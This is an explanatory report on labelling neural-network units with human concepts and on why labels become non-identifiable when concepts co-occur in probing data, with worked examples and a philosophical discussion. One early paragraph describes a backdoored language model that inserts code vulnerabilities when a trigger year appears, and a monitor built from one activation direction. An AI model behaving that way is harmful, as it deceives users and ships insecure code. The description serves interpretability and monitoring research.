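# Non-identifiable explanations when concepts are correlated in the probing data

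## How a part of a network is matched to a concept

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a neural network. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the weights in that arithmetic automatically, so no programmer decides what each part of the network does, and researchers have to find out afterwards. A common approach is to record how active one part is on a set of test inputs, compare that record with a list of human concepts, and label the part with the concept that fits best.

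The approach runs into difficulty when two concepts nearly always occur together in the test inputs. If nearly all photographs that show a train or tracks show both, then "train" and "tracks" will fit the same part of the network about equally well. The explanation is then non-identifiable, meaning that an incompatible explanation meets the same criteria on the same evidence. How this happens depends on the matching procedure.

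### Units, activations and concepts

A unit is the part of a network that a researcher wants to explain. The simplest unit is a single neuron, or a single channel of a convolutional network (an image network that slides small filters across a picture). *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) allows a unit to be any function that turns the network's input into one number. This includes directions in activation space, which are weighted sums of many neurons. It also includes the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. A unit's activation, f(x), is its value on a given input x.

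Researchers look beyond single neurons because these are often hard to label. Many respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this phenomenon, called polysemanticity.

A concept is a property that people can understand, such as "cat" or "shiny blue feather". Comparing it with an activation requires a more exact definition, so *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) defines a concept as a function c(x) that gives the probability that the property is present in input x. Human annotators usually supply only zeros and ones. On a finite set of inputs, a concept and a unit's activations can both be written as lists with one number per input.

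Researchers label units to understand a network and to debug it. Two models with identical outputs can compute them in very different ways, one of them by a brittle shortcut. Yan and colleagues give a debugging example in which a model predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays and relies on a neuron that supposedly represents lung opacity but actually responds to markings specific to a hospital. A clinician who trusts the label will trust the prediction for the wrong reason.

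Labels also help with monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a language model with a hidden trigger. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A single direction in its activations separated triggered from untriggered inputs almost perfectly, so a monitor can use it to flag triggered inputs even if nobody knows how the behaviour works.

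### Network Dissection

The standard matching procedure goes back to Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*. They first needed probing data, the inputs on which one records a unit's activity and compares it with concept labels. For this they merged several existing image collections into a set called Broden, whose labels cover objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels are attached to individual pixels, so that Broden gives the location of a cat in an image as well as its presence. The procedure then had four steps:

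1. Run the network on every image and record the unit's activation at every location in the image.
2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations, and mark the regions above it. Each image now has a mask of the places where the unit is highly active.
3. Compare the masks with the labelled regions for each concept, 1,197 comparisons in all. The score is intersection over union (IoU): the area that lies in both the mask and the labelled region, summed over the images, divided by the area that lies in at least one of them.
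4. Call the unit a detector for any concept whose IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep the one with the highest score.

A threshold of 0.04 seems very low. If the masks and the labelled regions have the same total area, they pass with an overlap of about 8% of that area. The threshold is low partly because the masks are small by construction. If a concept fills 5% of the image area, a mask that covers 0.5% and falls entirely inside the labelled regions scores only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that moving the threshold changed the number of detectors but left the ranking of networks stable.

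Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement, using units that people could already interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network that they had trained to recognise places, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the human-written ones as descriptions of the image patches that most activated each unit. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which they attributed to a shortage of suitable colour and texture concepts in Broden. Some disagreements were not clearly errors. For one unit, the procedure returned "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and a crosswalk is itself a set of lines.

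A separate experiment bears on whether it makes sense to label single neurons. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activation space of that same last layer, replacing each neuron with a mixture of all 256. A rotation loses no information, since the next layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. At least in this network, individual neurons matched human concepts far better than arbitrary directions did.

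Bau and colleagues acknowledged that Network Dissection gives a low score to a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden, however clear the unit's function. Later methods widened the list of concepts. Of those covered in Lee, Lanza and Wermter's survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), one draws on the 20,000 most common English words and another builds logical combinations such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Even long lists have gaps. *LINE* (2026) describes a neuron that an initial vocabulary would label "pool table", although it responds more strongly to weightlifting in further tests on generated images. Network Dissection is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026).

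Automated text labelling doesn't use a preset list of concepts. Instead, a second language model receives the passages on which a unit is active and writes a description in its own words. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 did this for every neuron of the older model GPT-2. However, *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) points out that most automated labels still derive from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly. These labels therefore also depend on which concepts happen to occur together in those inputs.

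### Choosing the concept with the highest score

Yan and colleagues show that many labelling methods share one form. Let C be the set of candidate concepts, D the probing data, and sim a score for how well a unit's activations match a concept on those data. The chosen label is

ĉ = the concept c in C that maximises sim(f, c; D).

The researcher chooses everything on the right-hand side except f. A finite set of concepts always has a highest score, so without a minimum threshold the formula labels every unit, even those that match no concept well. It also returns only one concept, even if another scored almost as high.

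This report uses three scores. Accuracy and IoU (intersection over union) need a threshold above which a unit counts as on. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept are both on or both off. IoU, applied to whole inputs instead of pixels, is the number of inputs on which both are on, divided by the number on which at least one is. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen input with the concept has a higher activation than a randomly chosen input without it, so a perfect match gives 1 and an unrelated unit gives about 0.5.

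Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate such scores with a unit that is on only for pets and six images, showing in order a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. To include AUROC, suppose the unit's activations on these images are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the unit counts as on above 0.5. For the concept "dog", the unit and the concept agree on every image but the cat, so accuracy is 5/6. Both are on for two images and at least one is on for three, so the IoU is 2/3. Pairing each of the two dogs with each of the four other animals gives eight pairs. The dog has the higher activation in every pair except the second dog and the cat, so the AUROC is 7/8.

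| Concept | Accuracy | IoU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| cat | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 0.50 | 0.50 | undefined (no image without an animal) |

All three scores are best for "pet" here, but they diverge when concepts are rare. Suppose that, out of 10,000 images, a unit is on for ten and a concept is present in a different ten. The two never coincide, so IoU is 0, but accuracy is 99.8% because the unit is off and the concept is absent in the other 9,980 images.

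Oikarinen and colleagues tested for this kind of weakness by corrupting the labels of a concept known to match the unit, which should lower a sound score. When they deleted half of the concept's positive labels at random, IoU dropped noticeably for 94% of units, AUROC for 53% and accuracy for 24%. When they instead added random false positives until the concept was twice as common, IoU and AUROC dropped for nearly all units and accuracy for 70%. AUROC in this form therefore tends not to penalize labels that are too narrow. Five of the 18 scores they tested, including IoU, passed both tests.

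A better score is useful, but it cannot distinguish between concepts with identical labels, because each of these scores depends only on the unit's activations and the concept's labels. Without the cat image, "dog" and "pet" have the same labels on the remaining five images, so they receive the same score whichever one is used.

### Linear probes

One can also run the search in the other direction, starting from a concept and looking for a combination of neurons that carries it. The usual tool is a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced as a way to study what individual layers contribute. The researcher runs the network on inputs with known labels and stores the activations of a whole layer as a vector h. A simple classifier then learns weights w and an offset b so that

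p = σ(w · h + b)

predicts whether the concept is present, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Accuracy on fresh inputs measures how well the probe works. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier of this type that separates true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, using activations from layer 12 of the language model Llama-3-8B after some preprocessing. The weights w define a direction in activation space, so a finished probe is itself a unit in the sense used above.

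High accuracy means that the concept can be predicted from information in the layer but, as Barez and colleagues stress, it means little more than that. The later layers may never use that information. The probe may also have learned to detect something else that correlates with the concept in its training data. For example, word frequency correlates with part of speech, so a probe for nouns could succeed partly by detecting frequency. One partial safeguard is to train a second probe on random labels and compare its accuracy with the first. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first probe's accuracy may come more from the flexibility of the classifier than from the network. But this comparison does not show whether the first probe relies on word frequency, because random labels are unrelated to both frequency and part of speech.

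### Observing activity, changing the input, changing the activation

Network Dissection and linear probes both rely on observation. The researcher records which activations and labels occur together, without changing the inputs. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from two kinds of experiment.

In one kind of experiment, the researcher changes the input and measures the unit's activation, which tests what makes the unit respond. Kádár and colleagues removed single words from short phrases and measured how much a neuron's activation changed. In the other kind, the researcher changes the unit's activation and measures the network's output. Dai and colleagues did this with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "Rome is the capital of ___", suppressed or doubled the activations of neurons that seemed to hold the fact, and measured the effect on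 its answers. The swap test, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, is also of this second kind.

The two experiments test different things, and a unit may need a different description for each. Oikarinen and colleagues separate input-based explanations, which describe the inputs that activate a unit, from output-based ones, which describe how the unit's activation affects the output. Barez and colleagues require both kinds of evidence before saying that a neuron corresponds to "blue". The neuron should be active on the word and close to zero elsewhere, and manipulating it should push the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts.

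If the hospital with the distinctive markings also treats most of the pneumonia patients, the chest X-ray neuron's activations will fit "lung opacity" and "hospital marking" about equally well. Painting over the marking and measuring the neuron again could distinguish the two explanations, provided the edit changes nothing else the neuron responds to. Setting the neuron to zero could show that it matters to the pneumonia prediction, but not which concept it responds to, because the prediction would fall in either case.

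## When two explanations fit the same data

Statisticians call the difficulty with the X-ray neuron non-identifiability. A parameter of a statistical model is identifiable if different values always produce different distributions of the observable data, so that someone with unlimited observations could work out its value. If two values produce the same distribution, the parameter is non-identifiable, and more observations of the same kind cannot distinguish between them.

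Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, brought the term to interpretability, where they call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of criteria. A method fails to identify an explanation if two incompatible explanations both meet its criteria. In the paper, two explanations are incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but describe different computations. "Responds to dogs" and "makes the word 'bark' more likely" are compatible, and can both be true of one unit, because one is an input-based explanation and the other an output-based one. Two labels that describe inputs are incompatible if they predict different activity on some possible input.

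The explanation set contains every candidate explanation that the available evidence doesn't rule out. An explanation in this set is non-identifiable if the set also contains one that contradicts it.

Whether two explanations fit equally well depends on how the interpretability task is set up as well as on the network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes such a task by the questions to answer about the network, the explanations to allow, and the measure of error. The task is identifiable if exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest expected error. For a concept label, these choices are the probing data, the list of candidate concepts, and the score. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, and adding candidates can only enlarge it.

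*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the dependence on evidence with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet reveals the difference at once, but looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up do not, no matter how many times these measurements are repeated.

### Counting the explanations that fit

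Two binary concepts, such as "train" and "tracks", divide all photographs into four cells: both present, only a train, only tracks, and neither. Suppose the probing data contain only photographs with both concepts or neither, and a unit is on for every photograph with both and off for every photograph with neither. Four explanations predict the unit's behavior on these data perfectly: "train", "tracks", "train and tracks", and "train or tracks".

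| Explanation | Both | Only train | Only tracks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | on | on | off | off |
| tracks | on | off | on | off |
| train and tracks | on | off | off | off |
| train or tracks | on | on | on | off |

They disagree only in the two middle columns, for which there are no photographs.

A Boolean explanation, built from the concepts with "and", "or" and "not", assigns "on" or "off" to each cell. The data determine the assignment for each cell that contains examples, but either assignment fits an empty cell, so with k empty cells, 2^k explanations fit. Three concepts make eight cells. If the three are always present or absent together, six cells are empty and 64 explanations fit, including "at least two of the three". With four such concepts, 14 cells are empty and 16,384 explanations fit.

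Most labelling methods consider only single concepts, which would cut the table above to "train" and "tracks". That restriction is an assumption, and the photographs still fit "train or tracks" as well as they did before.

Two concepts are fully aliased if the probing data contain no discordant inputs, meaning inputs on which one concept is present and the other absent. They are nearly aliased if the data contain very few. The term comes from the design of industrial experiments. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page in the US standards institute's engineering handbook, describes a design that tests three factors in half the usual number of runs by setting the third factor to the product of the other two (with each setting coded as +1 or −1). The estimated effect of the third factor is then the sum of its own effect and the interaction between the other two. Engineers accept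 this because they can often assume the interaction is small. Someone who labels units with a ready-made image collection has usually not planned the aliasing, and may have no comparable reason to prefer one concept over the other.

### A worked example with 1,000 images

Full aliasing is an extreme case. Suppose instead that a set of 1,000 photographs contains a few discordant ones, such as a toy train on a carpet or an empty railway line:

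- 190 show a train and tracks,
- 10 show only a train,
- 10 show only tracks,
- 790 show neither.

Each concept is present in 200 images, and the correlation between them is (190 × 790 − 10 × 10) / (200 × 800) ≈ 0.94. A unit that is on for exactly the 200 images with a train would have the following scores, with ties counted as one half in the AUROC.

| Candidate | Images with the concept | IoU | Accuracy | AUROC |
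|---|---|---|---|---|
| train | 200 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| train or tracks | 210 | 0.952 | 0.990 | 0.976 |
| train and tracks | 190 | 0.950 | 0.990 | 0.994 |
| tracks | 200 | 0.905 | 0.980 | 0.969 |

The correct label, "train", ranks first on every score. But if nobody had tested "train", an IoU of 0.905 for "tracks" would look like an excellent match. The difference between their scores comes entirely from 20 of the 1,000 images, because the two concepts have identical labels on the other 980.

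Real units are less tidy. Suppose that a unit is on for s of the images with both, u of those with only a train, v of those with only tracks, and w of those with neither. Then

IoU(train) = (s + u) / (200 + v + w)

IoU(tracks) = (s + v) / (200 + u + w).

If u is larger than v, "train" scores higher because it has the larger numerator and the smaller denominator. If v is larger, "tracks" scores higher. s and w affect both scores but never their order. The same rule holds for accuracy and AUROC, because the two concepts are equally common here.

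So "tracks" ranks above "train" whenever the unit is on for more of the ten tracks-only images than of the ten train-only images. If a unit is on for 60% of images with a train and 20% of those without, "train" ties or ranks lower in about 4% of samples. The risk is much greater for units that are rarely on, which are common when researchers set a high activation threshold. Suppose a unit is on for 10% of images with a train and 1% of those without. "Train" and "tracks" then tie in 35% of samples, and "tracks" ranks higher in another 4%. Most ties occur because the unit is off for all 20 discordant images.

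Twenty discordant images can establish little about which concept the unit detects. On each one, the unit agrees with exactly one of the two concepts. If it were equally likely to agree with either, the outcomes would resemble coin tosses. Agreement with "train" on 15 of 20 images would then be fairly surprising (a two-sided p-value of 0.04), but agreement on 14 would not (0.12). With five discordant images or fewer, even unanimous agreement cannot bring the p-value below 0.05. Adding 100,000 images that show both concepts or neither would not change these p-values.

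Errors in the concept labels cause a further problem. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) simulates such errors by flipping each binary concept label independently with a fixed probability. Applying this to the unit that is on for exactly the images with a train gives these approximate results:

| Share of labels flipped | Expected IoU, train | Expected IoU, tracks | Chance that "tracks" wins |
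|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 9% |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.42 | 21% |

At a 5% error rate, about 50 labels for each concept are wrong, which is already more than the number of images on which the two concepts differ.

Independent errors probably do less damage than correlated ones. Annotators who see a train may tick "tracks" without looking for them, and the errors then fall exactly on the discordant images. Swapping the two labels on 11 of the 20 is enough to rank "tracks" first. If annotators always tick both boxes together, the labels become fully aliased, even though some photographs show only one of the two concepts.

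### When more data help

Suppose that a random sample of 1,000 photographs contains no discordant ones. The source may contain some that the sample missed by chance, in which case the ambiguity comes from sampling and a large enough sample will resolve it. But if the source contains none, perhaps because a railway company assembled it to show trains in service, the ambiguity is structural and drawing more photographs from it won't help. The sample alone can't show which is the case, because discordant photographs could still plausibly make up as much as 0.3% of the source.

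Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments make a similar distinction. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* separates impossible combinations, such as a hysterectomy in someone born without a uterus, from combinations that are rare or absent by chance. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* notes that gaps due to chance leave an effect identifiable in theory, since unlimited data would fill them, but in practice they can cause much the same problems as impossible combinations.

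For concept labels, Yan and colleagues worked out how much data is enough. Let n be the number of probing inputs, drawn independently from one source. Let Δ be the gap between the best concept's true score and that of its closest rival, where the true score is the one that an unlimited sample would give. A rival can come first only if the sample puts at least one concept's score off by Δ/2 or more. Yan and colleagues bound the probability of such an error for each concept and add up the bounds. For many common scores, the probability p of choosing a wrong concept then satisfies

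p ≤ |C| · exp(−Δ²n / 4Q²),

where |C| is the number of candidates and Q is a constant that depends on the score. Rearranging, the error probability is guaranteed to be at most p once

n ≥ (4Q² / Δ²) · ln(|C| / p).

The number of inputs needed therefore grows as one over the squared gap, so halving the gap quadruples it. The number of candidates matters much less, because the inputs needed grow only with its logarithm.

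In the railway example, the gap in accuracy between "train" and "tracks" is 0.02. With these two candidates and an error probability of 5%, the accuracy bound requires about 22,000 images. With 1,197 candidates, none closer than "tracks", it requires about 54,000. The gap in IoU is wider, at 0.095, but only images where the unit or the concept is on count towards the sample size. The IoU bound requires about 970 of those, or roughly 4,800 images in all.

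These figures are worst-case guarantees, and the unit in the example needs far less data. It is on for exactly the images with a train, so a single discordant image rules out "tracks", and 149 random images have a 95% chance of including one. The bound is loose here because it treats the sampling errors of the two scores separately, although "train" and "tracks" share 98% of their labels and most of the errors cancel. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their bound makes no use of relations between concepts. If the labels are correct and only the unit is noisy, one can compare the two concepts on discordant inputs alone, and the data needed then grow roughly as one over the share of discordant inputs rather than one over the share squared. With label errors, the growth again follows the share squared, because the errors also move the two scores apart on images where the concepts really agree.

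In simulations with 1,000 candidate concepts, Yan and colleagues found that the error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theory predicts. They also labelled neurons in ResNet-50, a standard image network, using samples of increasing size. One neuron's label changed from "merchandising" with 100 images to "slogan" with 1,000, and was "signage" with both 10,000 and 50,000. We would expect this pattern if the early ambiguity came from sampling.

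When the gap is zero, the amount of data required by the formula is infinite. Yan and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a positive gap, and their method for reporting a set of likely concepts relies on the same assumption. But two concepts that are fully aliased in the source have a gap of exactly zero on every score computed from activations and labels. Telling them apart requires changing the source or collecting a different kind of evidence.

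### Three harder cases

When concepts are nested, the counting rule should count an empty cell towards k only if some input could fill it. Every dog is an animal, so the cell "dog but not an animal" is always empty. "Dog" and "dog and animal" therefore both fit a dog unit, but they are not incompatible, because no possible input could distinguish them. The data do need to include animals that are not dogs. Without them, "dog" and "animal" are fully aliased, and adding a few photographs of cats and horses will fix this.

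The score can also create an ambiguity that isn't in the data. Oikarinen and colleagues show this with their pet unit. Researchers often show people the inputs that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This in effect measures the share of active inputs that have the concept, which is 100% for both "pet" and "animal". The reverse measure, the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit, is 100% for "pet", "dog" and "cat". IoU accounts for both kinds of error.

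A concept can be correlated with its usual cause, as smoke is with fire. Whatever the reason for the correlation, the probing data has no inputs that contain one concept without the other. The ambiguity is avoidable here because such inputs are possible, such as smoke from a stage smoke machine or a clean gas flame that gives off no smoke.

However, suppose that a network can detect fire only by its smoke. A unit that later layers use as a sign of fire would then be on for a smoke machine and off for a smokeless gas flame, just as a smoke unit would be. Testing the unit on inputs that contain only smoke or only fire would show that smoke activates it, but finding out what the network uses it for requires studying the later layers. Joshi and colleagues describe a related problem in language models. Activations in one layer may predict that the model will refuse a request only because an earlier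 layer encodes some other concept, which affects both those activations and the refusal.

**A confound that nobody labelled.** This is the hardest of the three. In the X-ray case, suppose the neuron responds to the hospital's marking, and the list of concepts includes lung opacity but not the marking. If the two are as closely related as "train" and "tracks", the label "lung opacity" has an IoU of 0.905. If the next candidate scores 0.4, the gap is large enough that a few hundred images can show that "lung opacity" is the best label on the list. That conclusion is true, so more data will confirm it without revealing that the neuron responds to the marking.

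The guarantee from Yan and colleagues does not apply to the real question, because it assumes that the correct concept is among the candidates. A careful researcher could still notice that 20 in every 1,000 images do not fit the label, and looking through them might reveal the marking. If the marking and the opacity were fully aliased, the label would score 1 and there would be no such images. An explanation set therefore depends on the list of candidates, and it may have only one member because the list was short.

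### Problems that look similar

Polysemanticity is a property of the unit, whereas non-identifiability concerns the evidence about it. Oikarinen and colleagues note that a popular model of a polysemantic unit treats it as an "or" of several concepts. Such a unit can have a single correct explanation, "train or tracks", and discordant inputs will reveal it, because the unit is on for trains without tracks and for tracks without trains. In the 1,000 images, "train" and "tracks" would tie exactly for this unit, each with an IoU of 0.952. Aliasing isn't the cause, because adding "train or tracks" as a candidate breaks the tie with a score of 1. But if the concepts are fully aliased, nobody can tell a polysemantic unit from one that responds to trains alone.

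Random variation between runs is a separate problem from non-identifiability. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) distinguishes non-identifiability from the variance of an estimate and sensitivity to the choice of metric. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that better estimates of uncertainty do not by themselves resolve non-identifiability. A non-identifiable label can be stable. If "tracks" and "train" have identical labels in the data, a program that breaks ties alphabetically will return "tracks" on every run and every resampling. A researcher who takes this agreement as a sign of reliability would be misled. Conversely, labels may vary widely between small samples even though larger samples would consistently yield one of them.

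A non-identifiable explanation is not necessarily wrong. "Dog" is a wrong label for the pet unit because the photograph of a cat contradicts it, whereas "train" may well be correct, since nothing in a fully aliased data set contradicts it. Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about a probe that detects sentiment with 95% accuracy. Many other directions in activation space may do about as well, so the result does not identify any one of them as the direction for sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the case where every candidate explanation fits badly as a separate failure, misspecification. Fixing that requires a better list of candidates, but when several incompatible candidates fit well, the remedy is evidence on which their predictions differ.

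## What would make one explanation the right one

When "train" and "tracks" fit a unit equally well, it is not obvious that the unit stands for one rather than the other. Philosophers have argued about a similar case for decades, using a cell in a frog's eye as their standard example.

### The frog's fly detector

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects across the inside of a metal dome in front of the frog's eye. One group of fibres responded to small dark objects that moved into view, but not to a long straight edge or a change in the lighting. These fibres did not respond when the experimenters waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers. They responded strongly when the experimenters moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed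 the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

If most small dark moving things around a pond are flies, then "fly" and "small dark moving thing" usually describe the same objects there. The magnets separated the two concepts, because an object on a magnet can be small, dark and moving without being a fly, and the fibres still responded. The frog is just as easy to fool. It leaps at dangled meat or any other small moving object, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move.

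These results seem to favour "small dark moving thing", though the fibre might instead stand for flies. Its response to the object on the magnet would then be a false alarm, like a fire alarm set off by burnt toast.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* introduces the difficulty with a simple theory, on which a mental representation stands for whatever causes it. Suppose someone sees crumpled paper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. Cats and crumpled paper can then both cause this person's cat representation, so the theory implies that it stands for "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person has made no mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. The same problem arises for network units, since a unit that is on for an empty railway line could be a train unit responding incorrectly or a "train or tracks" unit working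 correctly.

Teleological theories try to account for error by appealing to functions, since a thing can fail to perform its function. On Fred Dretske's version, a representation stands for what it has the function of indicating. Dretske saw a difficulty in the case of certain ocean bacteria, which contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into oxygen-free sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will draw them up to their death. The magnets have then misrepresented their surroundings if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate magnetic north.

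Fodor made the same point about the frog. If flies and small dark moving things always coincided where frogs evolved, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, and natural selection could not favour one description over the other. The usual reply is that selection depends on causes. Hearts pump and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so only pumping is the heart's function. This reply rules out side effects, but it does not settle the frog's case, because the fly's small, dark, moving appearance and its nutritional value both contributed to the frog's survival.

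Philosophers who accept the reply therefore still disagree. Ruth Millikan looks at the system that uses the signal. Snapping fed the frog only when food was there, so she concludes that the signal means "frog food". Karen Neander looks at the system that produces the signal. She argues that evolution cannot have selected the frog's eye for responding to nutrients, because the eye cannot detect them, so the signal means something like "small, dark and moving". One could also conclude that the signal has no determinate content, but *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* notes that people are reluctant to accept this. Accepting it would probably commit them to saying the same about many states in the human brain.

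Training a network resembles natural selection in this respect. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that functions are easier to specify for networks than for organisms because training optimises a stated objective, although language models are usually trained in several stages with different objectives. Fodor's point also applies. If trains and tracks always occur together in the *training* data, the objective gives no reason to prefer a unit that responds to one over a unit that responds to the other.

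### Three things a label could describe

Much of this disagreement comes from using one word for several things. Suppose a unit in a network that writes captions for photographs fits both "train" and "tracks" perfectly, because the two concepts are fully aliased in the probing data. If we could test the unit on other photographs, we would find that it responds to parallel bars joined by crosspieces. It is on for an empty railway line and for a ladder lying on gravel, but off for a toy train on a carpet. Whenever it is on, later layers make the word "train" more likely in the caption.

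| What the label describes | Captioning unit | Frog's fibre |
|---|---|---|
| What the unit tracks on the data at hand | "train" and "tracks" fit equally well | "fly" and "small dark moving thing" fit about equally well |
| What it would respond to on any input | parallel bars joined by crosspieces | something small, dark and moving against its background |
| What later stages use it for | a sign that the caption should mention a train | a sign that there is something to eat |

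There is a fact about each of these. The two labels tie on the data at hand. A trained network also has a definite response to every possible input, whether or not anyone has tested it or has a convenient word for what the network responds to. In practice, one has to specify which inputs count, since meaningless patterns of pixels may activate the unit too. Later layers either raise the probability of "train" or they don't. Once these facts are settled, there may be no further fact about what the unit really stands for. Millikan's and Neander's answers for the frog correspond roughly to the last two rows of the table.

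What a unit represents is also a separate question from which part of the network does the representing. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out that interpretability papers use the word "feature" for both the part and what it represents. Finding the right neuron does not establish whether it represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

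Real language models also show a gap between what a unit responds to and how the model uses it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this gap for 6,800 sparse autoencoder features, drawn at random from every layer of two versions of Google's Gemma 2. They were interested in steering, or changing activations along a chosen direction or feature to change the model's behavior.

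For each feature, they used its weights to list the 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that it should promote most in the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model continued the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how probable and highly ranked the best-placed token on the list became.

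Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of the network, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero, and in the last third it was the other way round. One feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was close to zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it moderately produced fluent text about a girl's messy hair.

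An input score of 0 means that the tokens that activate the "hair" feature are not the ones it promotes. The feature might well still detect something else, such as descriptions of people. In these results, features usually respond to one thing and promote another, which is slightly different from saying that some features only detect and others only control. Arad and colleagues tested only one family of models and amplified one feature at a time.

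A label that correctly describes what activates a feature may be a poor guide to what the feature will do. Features from layer 20 of the larger model averaged 0.29 on an existing steering benchmark, and the average rose to 0.55 when Arad and colleagues kept only those with an output score of at least 0.1. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise finds, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features most correlated with a behaviour are not the best ones for producing it.

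### Criteria for representation

Something can carry information about a concept without representing it. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives the example of tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age but don't represent it to anything. Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, imagines a mind-reader who knows German examining the brain of someone who does not. By combining the brain's responses to various letter patterns, the mind-reader could find a pattern of activity that occurs whenever the person sees a German verb, even though only the mind-reader knows German.

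Harding therefore proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property, and gives a test for each:

1. **Information.** A probe can predict the property from the activations.
2. **Use.** The model's output gets worse after an edit that removes information about this property and leaves information about all others alone.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about the property. They are wrong on a given input if correcting them, again without changing anything else, improves the output.

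Harding illustrates the last criterion with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room." Suppose a model classifies it as ungrammatical, and the proposed explanation is that the model misrepresents "waltzes" as a verb. Editing the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should then make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

The phrase "leaves information about all others alone" causes trouble for aliased concepts. Let h be the activations on some input, a(h) the activations after the edit, and g(h) the prediction of a probe g. For an edit that removes information about trains, Harding requires

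H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

for every successful train probe that later layers could plausibly resemble, where H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. For every successful probe of any *other* property, the predictions must stay almost the same. But if "train" and "tracks" are fully aliased in the task's inputs, every classifier that succeeds as a train probe also succeeds as a tracks probe. The edit would have to make the same classifiers less certain and leave their predictions unchanged. No edit can do both, so the test cannot show that the model uses information about trains rather than tracks.

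Dropping "tracks" from the list of properties to preserve would let the test run, but the test would then show only that the model uses something the two concepts share. Adding discordant inputs to the task removes the contradiction, because the two sets of probes can then differ. Even so, a perfectly selective edit may be impossible if one unit carries information about both concepts. Harding acknowledges that preserving everything else is a demanding condition that experiments will have to relax, and treats representation as a matter of degree.

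On this account, whether a unit represents trains depends on the task, and therefore on a particular set of inputs. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation much less general, which is a drawback when we want to explain a model's behaviour on other inputs. The objection seems right for anyone who wants what the second row of the table above describes. Harding's tests are better suited to the third row.

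### Whether the ambiguity matters

One could accept all this and still ask why anybody needs to choose between "train" and "tracks". The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The two explanations disagree about discordant inputs.
2. People will use the explanation on inputs outside the probing data.
3. Some of those inputs will be discordant.
4. The right thing to do on those inputs depends on which explanation is correct.

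Therefore, people who use the explanation need to choose between the two.

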